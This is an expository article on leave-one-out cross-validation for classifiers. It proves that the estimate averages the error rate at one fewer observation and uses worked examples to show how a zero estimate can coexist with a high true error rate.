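# Leave-one-out estimation of a classifier's error rate: why it is nearly unbiased and why a zero estimate does not show a zero error rate

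## How the leave-one-out estimate is computed

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates how often a classifier will be wrong on new objects, without needing any data beyond those used to build it. A classifier is a rule that assigns an object to one of several classes based on its measured features. For example, it might assign a tissue sample to a type of tumour based on its gene activity. The method removes one object from the data, builds a classifier from the rest, and checks whether this classifier labels the removed object correctly. It then puts the object back and does the same for each of the other objects. The leave-one-out estimate of the error rate is the share of objects labelled incorrectly.

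Statisticians value the leave-one-out estimate because it is nearly unbiased, which means that its average over many possible data sets is very close to the error rate they want to know. But a researcher who finds no leave-one-out errors among forty patients has only one data set, and she cannot tell from near-unbiasedness how far an estimate from one data set can be from the true error rate.

### Samples, classifiers and the error on old data

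A population is a probability distribution over objects, each with features $x$ and a true class label $y$. An observation is a pair $z = (x, y)$, and a sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ consists of $N$ independent draws from the population. A learning procedure $A$ turns a sample into a classifier, written $A(S)$. The procedure includes every step from the data to the finished classifier, such as picking the ten most promising features and then tuning a setting.

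The true error rate of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a new object from the same population:

$$R(f) = P\big(f(x) \neq y\big).$$

$R(f)$ is easy to estimate with an independent test set, meaning observations from the same population that were not used to build the classifier. The estimate is the fraction of these observations that the classifier gets wrong. Often there is no such set, because labelled objects were expensive and the analyst wanted to use all of them to build the classifier.

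The training error, the share of the sample that $A(S)$ gets wrong when it labels the same observations it was fitted to, is usually lower than the true error rate. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that noise in the data influences both the fit and its evaluation, so fitting accidents of the sample lowers the training error. The size of the gap depends on how flexible the procedure is. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, simulated samples of 14 observations from known populations and fitted a linear classifier to each. With two features, the training error averaged 26.2% over a thousand trials, against a true error rate of 35.6%. In a five-feature experiment, the two figures were 7.2% and 25.0%.

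The one-nearest-neighbour rule is an extreme case of this. It gives a new object the label of the closest observation in the sample. When the rule is applied to the sample itself, the closest observation to each object is that object, at distance zero. The training error is therefore 0 as long as no two observations share the same features. It would be 0 even if the labels had been assigned by tossing a fair coin, in which case the true error rate would be one half.

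### The procedure

Leave-one-out removes the overlap between fitting and testing at the smallest possible price in data. Write $S_{-i}$ for the sample without its $i$-th observation. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[A(S_{-i})(x_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. As an algorithm:

1. Take observation $z_i$ out of the sample, starting with $i = 1$.
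2. Run the whole learning procedure on the remaining $N-1$ observations to obtain the classifier $A(S_{-i})$.
3. Apply that classifier to $x_i$ and record an error if its label differs from $y_i$.
4. Put $z_i$ back and repeat for the next $i$, until every observation has been out once.
5. Divide the number of errors by $N$.
6. Run the procedure on all $N$ observations and put the resulting classifier, $A(S)$, to use.

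In a small example, each object has one feature, its position on a line. Three objects of class A are at 1, 2 and 4, and three of class B are at 5, 7 and 8. The learning procedure is one-nearest-neighbour, which for data like these puts the boundary halfway between the rightmost A and the leftmost B. Leaving out an object can shift this boundary.

| Object left out | True class | Boundary of the refit | Label from the refit | Error |
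|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.5 | A | no |
| 2 | A | 4.5 | A | no |
| 4 | A | 3.5 | B | yes |
| 5 | B | 5.5 | A | yes |
| 7 | B | 4.5 | B | no |
| 8 | B | 4.5 | B | no |

The estimate is 2/6, or 33%. If the object at 4 is moved to 3 and the object at 5 to 6, the boundary falls at 4 when the object at 3 is left out, and at 5 when the object at 6 is left out. Both objects are still on the correct side of the boundary when left out, as are the other four. The estimate is now 0/6, so a sample of only six objects can give a zero estimate.

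### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

The calculation involves $N+1$ classifiers. Each of the $N$ refits is tested on one object and then discarded, while $A(S)$, the classifier the analyst keeps, is never tested. In the example, both samples of six objects give the same $A(S)$, with its boundary at 4.5, which is the midpoint of 4 and 5 and also of 3 and 6. This classifier has only one true error rate on any given population, but the leave-one-out estimate is 33% from one sample and 0% from the other.

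So one has to say which error rate the estimate is an estimate of. There are three candidates. One is $R(A(S))$, the true error rate of the classifier in hand. Another is the mean error rate at size $N$,

$$R_N = E\big[R(A(S))\big],$$

the average of that true error rate over all samples of $N$ observations; it describes the procedure and not any particular classifier. The last is $R_{N-1}$, the same average for samples with one observation fewer.

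Numbers help here. Suppose that objects fall uniformly on the line from 0 to 9, and that everything below 4.5 belongs to A and everything above it to B. The classifier with its boundary at 4.5 then has a true error rate of exactly 0. Other samples of six do worse. If all six objects land on the same side, nearest-neighbour gives every new object the same label and is wrong on half of them. Otherwise the boundary sits midway between the two objects that flank 4.5, and the error rate is the boundary's distance from 4.5 as a fraction of the line. Averaging over all the positions gives

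$$R_N = 2^{-N} + \frac{N(N-1)}{4}\int_0^1 \min(s, 1-s)^2\,(1-s)^{N-2}\,ds,$$

where $s$ is the gap between the two flanking objects, again as a fraction of the line. This works out at 7.9% for $N = 6$ and 9.9% for $N = 5$. The sample with objects at 4 and 5 thus has a leave-one-out estimate of 33%, a classifier that never errs, and mean error rates of 7.9% and 9.9%. Change the population so that 30% of the labels, picked at random, are the wrong way round, and the boundary at 4.5 will mislabel 30% of new objects. Six objects will still all carry their proper labels about 12% of the time, so the sample with a zero estimate remains quite possible.

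The estimate matches $R_{N-1}$ on average, because each refit uses $N-1$ observations and is tested on the one left out. *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) gives the same explanation for the "almost" in "almost unbiased". The difference from $R_N$ is normally small, and it usually makes the estimate slightly too high, since most procedures improve with more data. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, considered this conservatism minor compared with the gain in realism over the training error.

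$R_{N-1}$ may differ from the true error rate of the classifier in hand. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), cross-validation evaluates the algorithm, averaged over random training sets, and not necessarily the predictor that the analyst has just fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for least-squares regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance, where the prediction is a number and is judged by squared error. There the true error of the fitted model depends on the sample's responses only through the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends on them only through the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values. By a classical result, coefficients and residuals are independent when the features are held fixed, so the estimate carries no information on whether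 this fit is better or worse than usual for the same features.

That theorem does not cover classification, but Efron's classification simulations suggest the same conclusion. He compared the correction that leave-one-out adds to the training error with the correction each sample needed. Across his five experiments, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.21 to +0.03. On this evidence, an analyst can use leave-one-out to judge whether a procedure tends to work on samples of this size, but can learn very little from it about whether this sample was a lucky one.

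### Where the method came from

Lei traces the idea of testing a prediction on data that did not produce it to Larson, who split a sample in two in a 1931 study of regression. Leaving out one observation at a time came later, in work on classification. Stone credits its development to Lachenbruch, who followed a suggestion in a 1963 authorship study by Mosteller and Wallace, and the usual reference is a 1968 paper by Lachenbruch and Mickey. Mosteller and Tukey, also in 1968, gave what Stone considered the first clear general statement of the method, and wrote that repeating the exercise for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". The standard reference in the Soviet Union is Luntz and Brailovsky's *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition* (1969), which later papers on support vector machines cite for the near-unbiasedness of the estimate.

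Stone extended the idea beyond classification and used it to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. He also distinguished it from the jackknife, which also omits observations one at a time, but does so to correct the bias of some other statistic. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

### What N refits cost

Mosteller and Tukey already worried that fully refitting the classifier for every observation might take too much computation. Done this way, leave-one-out takes $N$ times as much computation as fitting the classifier once. That is negligible for a simple rule and a few dozen patients, but infeasible for a large neural network. *Generalization through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with about 60 million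 parameters, which one would have to train about ten million times on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The common alternative is to leave out a fifth or a tenth of the sample at a time, which needs only five or ten refits but trains each of them on noticeably fewer observations.

Some procedures need no refitting, and nearest-neighbour rules are the simplest case. An object's $k$ nearest neighbours in the sample without it are its $k+1$ nearest neighbours in the full sample, minus the object itself. Hjort (1986) therefore concluded in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* that, for such rules, the leave-one-out estimate takes no more computation than the training error. *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (2024) obtains the corresponding result for predicting numbers. Hjort also derived correction factors for linear and quadratic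 classifiers that assume normally distributed features, so that one pass over the data gives both the training error and the leave-one-out estimate.

The best-known shortcut belongs to least squares. Let $X$ be the matrix of features, let $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, and let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted value for observation $i$ from the single fit to all $N$ observations. The error that the refit without observation $i$ would make on it is then

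$$\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - h_{ii}},$$

where $h_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H$ and measures how strongly an observation pulls the fit towards itself. *Cross-validation* (2017), a French-language treatment, notes that the whole estimate therefore costs as much as one training run. The formula serves for classification too, if one codes the two classes as $+1$ and $-1$ and predicts by the sign of the fitted value. A little algebra shows that the refit mislabels observation $i$ exactly when $y_i \hat y_i < h_{ii}$, whereas the training error counts an observation only when $y_i \hat y_i < 0$. An object that sits on the right side of the boundary merely because it dragged the boundary there fails the leave-one-out condition and passes the other. Bachmann and colleagues use a version of the same formula for kernel methods, which very wide neural networks resemble in their training,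 and extend it to the leave-one-out accuracy with any number of classes.

Where no exact formula exists, as in penalised logistic regression, statisticians approximate the leave-one-out estimate. They fit the model once to all the data. Then, for each observation, they take a single Newton step, a correction computed from the slope and curvature of the fitting criterion, towards the solution without that observation. This needs a smooth criterion, but many popular penalties, which set some coefficients to exactly zero, are not smooth. A common workaround assumes that removing one observation leaves the same coefficients at zero, which is generally not quite true. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out ...*, proved that this assumption adds little error when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. The expected gap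 between the exact and approximate estimates is at most of order $\log^{3/2}(N)/\sqrt{N}$, which, apart from the logarithm, is the order of the usual error of exact leave-one-out. Their result is for the average prediction loss, not for a count of misclassified objects.

Either kind of shortcut can leave out part of the procedure that produced the classifier. For example, Hjort's quick formula for classifiers that use kernel density estimates keeps the degree of smoothing fixed at the value chosen from the full sample. If the analyst used the labels to choose that value, the formula computes the leave-one-out estimate for a procedure that does not include the choice.

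## Why its average matches the error rate with one fewer observation

The match between the average leave-one-out estimate and the mean error rate at size $N-1$ is exact:

$$E[\mathrm{LOO}] = R_{N-1}.$$

This holds for good and bad learning procedures alike, and the proof takes four short steps.

### The proof

Let $e_i$ equal 1 if the refit without observation $i$ mislabels that observation, and 0 if it does not.

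1. By definition, $\mathrm{LOO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i$.
2. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so $E[\mathrm{LOO}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E[e_i]$.
3. Hold the $N-1$ observations in $S_{-i}$ fixed. The classifier $A(S_{-i})$ is then fixed too. The observation $z_i$ is independent of them and comes from the same population, so for this classifier it is simply a new object. The probability of an error on it is therefore the classifier's true error rate: $E[e_i \mid S_{-i}] = R(A(S_{-i}))$.
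4. Now let $S_{-i}$ vary. It is a sample of $N-1$ independent observations, so the average of $R(A(S_{-i}))$ is $R_{N-1}$ by definition. All $N$ terms in step 2 equal $R_{N-1}$, and so does their average.

For the nearest-neighbour rule on the line from 0 to 9, $R_5$ was 9.9%, so the leave-one-out estimates from all possible samples of six objects average 9.9%. No single sample can give that figure, because an estimate from six objects is always a multiple of one sixth.

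The indicators $e_i$ depend on one another, because any two refits share $N-2$ observations and each of the two left-out objects helped to build the classifier that labels the other. Step 2 is still valid, since expectations add up whether or not the quantities are independent. For example, if $N = 20$ and $R_{N-1} = 20\%$, the estimate averages 20% both when the indicators are independent and when all twenty always take the same value. In the first case, the estimate falls from 10% to 30% in about 84% of samples. In the second, it is 0 in 80% of samples and 100% in the rest.

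An estimate can never exceed 1, so the identity implies that the probability of a zero estimate is at most $1 - R_{N-1}$. This limit is weak, since a procedure that mislabels half of all new objects may still produce a zero estimate in up to half of all samples. After stating the identity, Nedelko (2014) warns in *Exact and empirical estimation of misclassification probability* that an estimate of 0 is no reason to expect a misclassification probability of 0. The $N$ tests are not independent trials, and how far a single estimate can stray from the true error rate depends on the procedure. If they were independent, the estimate would typically lie within about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the true error rate. Kearns and Ron (1997) describe this intuition for trusting a single estimate in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*.

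### Does the order of the observations matter?

Kearns and Ron prove the identity for symmetric procedures, which return the same classifier regardless of the order of the observations. They consider this a very mild assumption because shuffling the sample beforehand makes any procedure symmetric. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, also assume symmetry and note that earlier work commonly does.

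When the observations are independent, the identity does not require symmetry. Kearns and Ron use symmetry in this proof only to replace every $E[e_i]$ with $E[e_1]$. But deleting one entry from a list of $N$ independent draws leaves $N-1$ independent draws, whose distribution is the same whichever entry is deleted. So the $E[e_i]$ are equal for any procedure.

This holds even for an extremely unsymmetric learner that gives every new object the label of the first observation on its list. If 30% of a two-class population belongs to class 1, a new object's label differs from the first observation's with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$, at every sample size. In leave-one-out, $N-1$ of the refits copy the label of $z_1$, and the refit without $z_1$ copies the label of $z_2$. Each refit mislabels its left-out object with probability 42%, so the estimate also averages 42%.

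Symmetry matters when the refits follow different rules. For example, a procedure might give later rows of the data more weight and keep the original row numbers after a deletion. The refit without row 3 then has a different mean error rate from the refit without row 90, and the mean of the leave-one-out estimate is the average of $N$ different rates. *Weighted persistence intensity regression* (2026), a paper on predicting topological summaries of data, separates the two cases. Its general result is an average over the risks of all the refits, which reduces to a single risk if relabelling the observations merely relabels the refits.

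The proof also works under a weaker assumption than independence. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) assume only that the observations are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Their lemma shows that when a neural network is trained without some subset of the data, its average loss on that subset equals, in expectation, the population loss of a network trained the same way on a sample smaller by the size of the subset. Leave-one-out is the case where the subset is a single observation. The argument does not depend on how the network is trained, so the lemma covers any architecture, loss function or optimiser. In their abstract, Litman and Guo claim the same generality for a training objective they build on the lemma, in which each example in a small batch is used to test an update computed from the others.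 On a modular-division task, a network trained with this objective reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the standard optimiser AdamW.

### An example with exact numbers

Suppose objects are distributed uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1 and all belong to class 1. The learner, which is not given this information, predicts class 1 for any object at or above the smallest point in its sample and class 0 for any object below it. It misclassifies only new objects that fall below that smallest point, so its true error rate equals the point's position.

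If leave-one-out removes the smallest point, the cut-off moves to the second smallest, and the refitted classifier mislabels the removed point. If it removes any other point, the cut-off doesn't change, and the refitted classifier labels the removed point correctly. Leave-one-out therefore always mislabels exactly one of the $N$ points, giving an estimate of $1/N$.

The mean error rates follow from the distribution of the smallest of $n$ uniform points, which exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^n$. Its mean is

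$$R_n = \int_0^1 (1-t)^n\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

So $R_{N-1} = 1/N$, which is exactly the estimate, and $R_N = 1/(N+1)$. At $N = 20$ these are 0.0500 and 0.0476, so the estimate has an upward bias of 0.0024. The estimate is 5% for every sample, but the trained classifier's true error rate varies and exceeds 13.9% in one sample out of twenty.

Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, use the mirror image of this learner, which puts the cut-off at the largest point of class 1. They show that, contrary to a plausible argument, a correct label for the left-out object gives a clue to which object it was. The correct label rules out that largest point, because leaving it out always causes an error.

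The example also shows how to use the identity in reverse. Since exactly one of the $N+1$ objects fails when left out, the mean error rate at size $N$ must be $1/(N+1)$, which we can find without the integral. Theorists often argue this way, adding an imaginary extra observation to the sample and counting how many of the $N+1$ could fail. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, call the identity well known, credit it to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), and use it to bound an error rate. The one-observation difference doesn't matter in such proofs because the theorist chooses the sample size, but an analyst with only $N$ observations has to accept the difference between $R_{N-1}$ and $R_N$.

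### How large the bias can be

That difference is the bias that makes the estimate only nearly unbiased. It equals the amount by which the $N$-th observation lowers the mean error rate, and for most procedures it shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. If the mean error rate with $N$ observations exceeds its limiting value by $c/N$, the bias is $c/(N(N-1))$. A procedure that is 5 percentage points above its limiting value at $N = 100$ therefore has a bias of about 0.05 points.

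Leaving out more than one observation at a time increases the bias. Nachum and colleagues note that the estimate from each left-out group of $m$ observations is unbiased for the procedure trained on the other $N-m$. With the smallest-point learner and 20 observations, the average estimate is 5.26% when 2 observations are left out at a time, 5.88% with 4, and 9.09% with 10. The mean error rate after training on all 20 is 4.76%.

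The bias can also have the opposite sign. Suppose that 60% of the population has label 1, and a rule gives every new object the more common label in the sample, or label 0 if there is a tie. With 19 observations a tie is impossible, and the rule's mean error rate is 43.7%. With 20, a tie sometimes makes the rule choose label 0, and the mean error rate is 44.9%. The leave-one-out estimate from 20 observations is therefore 1.2 percentage points too low on average.

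The bias can be large, because the identity does not restrict how a procedure's behaviour changes with the sample size. Suppose again that every object belongs to class 1, and that the procedure predicts 1 for everything if it receives an even number of observations and 0 for everything if the number is odd. With 21 observations, each refit uses 20 and makes no errors. The estimate is therefore 0 in every sample, which matches $R_{20} = 0$, but the classifier trained on all 21 observations is always wrong.

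Nobody would use that procedure. Kearns and Ron needed a subtler one for a proof, which also treats odd and even samples differently. A quarter of their population sits at each of two special points, and every classifier the procedure can choose mislabels one of the two. The other half is spread over an interval on which the correct label switches $d$ times, at evenly spaced points. If $N$ is even, the procedure picks the evenly spaced switches whenever they fit the sample. If $N$ is odd, it places every switch as far to the left as the sample allows. When $N$ is even, the classifier trained on the full sample is right on the whole interval and has a true error rate of about 25%, but each refit has an odd number of observations and gets all $d$ switches slightly wrong. The estimate is then too high by an amount of order $d/N$, which is roughly ten percentage points for 20 switches and 200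 observations.

The bias can also be large without odd-even tricks. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, analyse a learner that follows one sensible rule at every sample size. Each object is a list of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$, where $q$ is a prime, and all such lists are equally likely. An object's class is the remainder when a weighted sum of its numbers is divided by $q$. The weights are fixed but unknown to the learner, which picks at random one of the sets of weights that reproduce every label in the sample. Two different sets of weights agree on exactly $1/q$ of all objects, so the true error rate is 0 if the learner picks the correct weights and $1 - 1/q$ otherwise.

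Each observation supplies one linear equation for the $d$ weights. If $d$ observations give independent equations, only the correct weights remain, whereas $d-1$ such observations leave $q$ possibilities. Putting $d = 10$ and $q = 11$ into the formulas of Nachum and colleagues gives these mean error rates:

| Observations $N$ | Average leave-one-out estimate, $R_{N-1}$ | Mean error rate of the classifier in hand, $R_N$ |
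|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 8.2% |
| 11 | 8.2% | 0.75% |
| 12 | 0.75% | 0.07% |

At $N = 10$ the leave-one-out estimate is too high by 74.5 percentage points on average. About 90% of samples of that size determine the weights completely, so the classifier trained on all ten observations makes no errors. In these samples, each refit has only nine equations and chooses among eleven sets of weights, ten of them wrong. Each wrong set mislabels the left-out object, because only the correct weights satisfy all ten equations. Every left-out object is therefore mislabelled with probability 10/11. With two more observations, the bias falls below one point. The bias is large only where the learning curve drops steeply, and an analyst with a single sample does not know whether it does so at her sample size.

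### What the proof needs

All the conditions come from step 3. The left-out observation must be a new object for the classifier that labels it, and it must come from the population in which the analyst will use the classifier.

Many medical samples have different class proportions from the population. A study may recruit 20 patients and 20 healthy people although only 2% of the people it will screen are ill. If leave-one-out mislabels 30% of the patients and 5% of the healthy people, the overall estimate is 17.5%, but the same rates in a population with 2% ill give an error rate of $0.02 \times 30\% + 0.98 \times 5\% = 5.5\%$. Researchers can correct for this by computing a separate estimate for each class, as Hjort does in presenting Lachenbruch and Mickey's method, and then weighting the estimates by the classes' true proportions. The proof holds for each class separately, with one fewer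 training observation from that class.

Independence fails most clearly when a data file contains duplicates. If every patient appears twice, the classifier refitted without one copy is still trained on the other. The one-nearest-neighbour rule then classifies each patient by the remaining copy, so its leave-one-out estimate is 0 for the same reason as its training error. Relatives in a genetic study cause a milder form of the same problem. Successive measurements do too, because a patient's readings change little from one minute to the next. A left-out minute therefore has near-copies in the training data, while a new patient has none. Leaving out whole patients or whole families makes the argument valid again, as long as these groups are independent of each other. Lei develops the theory only for independent observations and refers to adapted forms of cross-validation for time series and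 spatial data.

If the observations are only exchangeable, the identity still holds, but for a narrower target. Suppose one scanner produces all the images in a sample and gives them the same tint. Reordering the images does not change their joint distribution, so the estimate's average is still the error rate on the next image from that scanner. The error rate on images from another hospital's scanner may be much higher.

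Each refit must also repeat the whole fitting procedure without the left-out observation. The proof in *Weighted persistence intensity regression* requires that observation to be independent of everything that went into the refit, including any random choices. An analyst breaks this requirement by selecting features on the full sample before leaving observations out, or by starting each refit of a neural network from the full-sample weights to save time. Litman and Guo meet the same difficulty in their training objective, which is exact for a batch that the network has never seen. Networks usually go through their training data many times, and from the second pass onwards the current weights already depend on the batch, so Litman and Guo have to bound the resulting discrepancy separately.

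## Zero leave-one-out errors with a true error rate of one half

Even if an analyst meets all these conditions, the identity fixes only the average of the estimate over many samples. How strongly a single result of no errors supports a low error rate depends on how often a procedure with a large error rate would produce it. The most favourable case, a finished classifier tested on $N$ independent objects, provides a basis for comparison.

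### No errors on an independent test set

A classifier with true error rate $p$ labels each test object correctly with probability $1-p$. The tests are independent, so it makes no errors on $N$ objects with probability $(1-p)^N$. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% therefore has about a 12% chance of making no errors on 20 objects.

Setting the probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on the error rate after a result of no errors:

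$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

If the true error rate were above this limit, the classifier would make no errors on fewer than 5% of test sets. The probability that the true error rate lies below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on which error rates were plausible before the test.

| Test objects $N$, no errors | 95% upper limit | $3/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
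| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The shortcut in the last column works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to Hanley and recommend that surgeons use it when they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication should still allow for a risk of up to 3%.

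The limit shrinks as $N$ grows but never reaches 0. Suppose a classifier is right about every object except those in a region that holds 1% of the population, such as a rare type of tumour. The probability that 100 test objects all miss that region is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With 299 objects it falls below 5%, but the probability of missing a region that holds 1/299 of the population is still 37%. So no finite test set can show that a classifier never errs, though zero errors on a large one do show that its error rate is low.

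### A procedure whose tests all agree

The calculation multiplies $N$ probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent, and the $N$ leave-one-out tests are not. Kearns and Ron constructed a procedure for which all $N$ tests always give the same result.

Number the objects in the population from 0 to $M-1$, where $M$ is even, and let them all be equally likely. The true label of every object is 0. The learner adds up the numbers of the objects in its sample, divides by $M$ and keeps the remainder $t$. Its classifier then predicts 1 for object $x$ if

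$$(x + t) \bmod M < M/2,$$

and 0 otherwise. As $x$ runs through the whole population, $(x+t) \bmod M$ takes each value from 0 to $M-1$ once. The classifier therefore predicts 1 for exactly half of the objects whatever the value of $t$, and its true error rate is always one half.

With $M = 10$, the remainder is the last digit of the sum. A sample of the objects 3, 8, 6 and 9 has the sum 26, so $t = 6$, and the classifier wrongly predicts 1 for the objects 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Leave-one-out on this sample goes as follows.

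| Object left out | Sum of the other three | $t$ for the refit | Objects the refit mislabels | Error on the left-out object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 3 | 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 | no |
| 8 | 18 | 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 9 | 17 | 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | no |

The estimate is 0/4, although each of the four refits mislabels half of the population, and so does the classifier that the analyst keeps.

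This happens because the refit without $x_i$ uses the sum without $x_i$, and the test then adds $x_i$ back in. Every test therefore compares the same number, the remainder $t$ of the full sample, with $M/2$. Every left-out object gets the correct label if $t$ is at least $M/2$, and the wrong label otherwise. Replacing the 9 in the sample by a 4 changes the sum to 21 and $t$ to 1, and the estimate rises to 100%.

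All remainders of the sum are equally likely, because the last object drawn is equally likely to be any of the $M$ objects, whatever the sum of the others. Half of all samples therefore give an estimate of zero and the other half an estimate of 100%. The average is exactly 50%, which is both $R_{N-1}$ and $R_N$, so the estimate does not have even the usual small bias, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points in every sample.

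The leave-one-out estimate for the sum rule is 0 in half of all samples, whether they hold 20 objects or 1,000, so a larger sample doesn't make a zero estimate less likely. If the tests were independent, a classifier that errs half the time would make no errors in 20 tests about once in a million attempts, and in 1,000 tests practically never.

The classifiers in this example are very simple: with the objects arranged in a circle, each one marks half of the circle. The family has a VC dimension of 2, which means that two is the largest number of objects its members can label in every possible combination. So the failure does not come from an overly flexible classifier fitting noise. Removing an observation changes which half of the objects the classifier gets wrong, but not the true error rate. Kearns and Ron devised the example to show that a steady true error rate does not by itself make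 leave-one-out accurate.

Nachum and colleagues found a mistake in another theorem of the same paper, one about whether accurate leave-one-out estimates require a steady true error rate. The arithmetic above is a complete proof of the sum rule and doesn't use that theorem.

### The largest possible chance of a zero estimate

By the identity, the probability of a zero estimate is at most $1-r$, where $r$ is the mean error rate at size $N-1$. A procedure reaches this limit only if its estimate is always 0 or 1, as it is for the sum rule.

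A small change to the rule makes it reach the limit for any other error rate $r$. The classifier now predicts 1 when $(x+t) \bmod M$ is below $rM$, with $M$ chosen so that $rM$ is a whole number. Each classifier then mislabels a share $r$ of the population. The left-out tests all fail if $t$ is below $rM$, which has probability $r$, and otherwise they all succeed.

For $r = 10\%$ and $N = 50$, the probability of a zero estimate can thus be as high as 0.90. A classifier that errs 10% of the time would make no errors in 50 independent tests with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. An analyst who treats the 50 left-out objects as an independent test set would conclude from a zero estimate that the error rate is probably below 5.8%. In the worst case, she would draw this false conclusion in nine samples out of ten.

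If nothing is known about the procedure, a zero estimate rules out a mean error rate $r$ at the 5% level only if $1-r$ is below 0.05. The upper limit is therefore 95% at every sample size, the same as for an independent test set of a single object. A theorem by Blum, Kalai and Langford in *Beating the Hold-Out* accounts for this match. They proved that if the sample is split into $k$ equal parts and each is left out in turn, the estimate is at least as accurate as a test on one part alone, which contains $N/k$ objects. The result applies to a classifier that picks one of the $k$ refits at random for each new object. In leave-one-out, each part is a single object, so the theorem guarantees only the accuracy of a test on a single object.

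An upper limit of 95% is of no practical use, since choosing between two classes by tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50%. The limit also applies only to the mean error rate at size $N-1$. Without further assumptions, a zero estimate sets no limit on the error rate of the classifier trained on all $N$ observations. For example, the odd-even procedure that was always right after 20 observations and always wrong after 21 had a zero estimate in every sample of 21.

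### Adding a memory

An analyst could detect the problem with the sum rule by checking its training error. The classifier trained on the sample 3, 8, 6 and 9 mislabels 6 and 8, so its training error is 50%.

A second change removes this warning sign. The learner now keeps a list of the objects in its sample and gives each of them the label it had there. It uses the sum rule for all other objects. The training error is now 0 for every sample. Unless the sample contains an object more than once, leaving it out removes it from the list, and the refitted classifier labels it by the sum rule. The leave-one-out estimate is therefore still 0 whenever $t$ is at least $M/2$.

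In a population of ten objects the memory is a real help. The classifier from the example now gets only 4, 5 and 7 wrong, and its true error rate falls to 30%. But the memory can correct at most $N$ of the $M$ objects in the population, so the true error rate is never below

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{M}.$$

With 100 observations from a population of 10,000 objects, the true error rate is at least 49%. Yet in half of all samples, the classifier makes no errors when the analyst tests it on the 100 objects it was fitted to, or when she leaves them out one at a time. Most real measurements are much closer to a large $M$ than to a small one. For example, two patients never have exactly the same gene activity, so a list of old patients gives no information about a new one.

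### A procedure that is good on average

The sum rule is useless in any case, since its mean error rate is one half. But a procedure with a low mean error rate is not necessarily safer, as Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) show for a well-known family of procedures in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed the one-inclusion graph algorithm for problems in which some member of a known family of classifiers is always right. Often, two members of the family fit the whole sample but disagree about a new object, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing between them. They proved that some rule keeps the mean error rate at or below $d/(N+1)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family. No procedure can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Usually more than one rule achieves the bound, and Warmuth later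 conjectured that all such rules give a low true error rate for nearly every sample, not just on average.

The counterexample of Aden-Ali and colleagues also relies on a sum and a remainder. A small version has 40 equally likely objects, numbered from 1 to 40. The learner is told that at most one of them has label 1, and in fact none does. It draws a sample of 20, all with label 0, and adds up the objects' numbers. If the sum is a multiple of 41, it predicts 1 for every object outside the sample. Otherwise it predicts 0 for every object.

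About one sample in 41 has such a sum. The classifier then mislabels every object outside the sample. At least 20 of the 40 objects are outside it, so the true error rate is at least 50%. For all other samples, the classifier makes no errors. The mean error rate is about 1.5%, well below the guaranteed limit of $1/21$, or 4.8%.

Leaving any object out of a bad sample gives a sum that is not a multiple of 41, because the full sum is a multiple of 41 and the number removed is between 1 and 40. Every refit therefore predicts 0 for all objects and labels the left-out object correctly, so the leave-one-out estimate is 0 for every bad sample. Some good samples contain one object whose removal leaves a multiple of 41, and the estimate for these is $1/20$, the highest value it takes for any sample. About 70% of samples have a zero estimate, and in about 3.5% of these the classifier mislabels at least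 half of the population.

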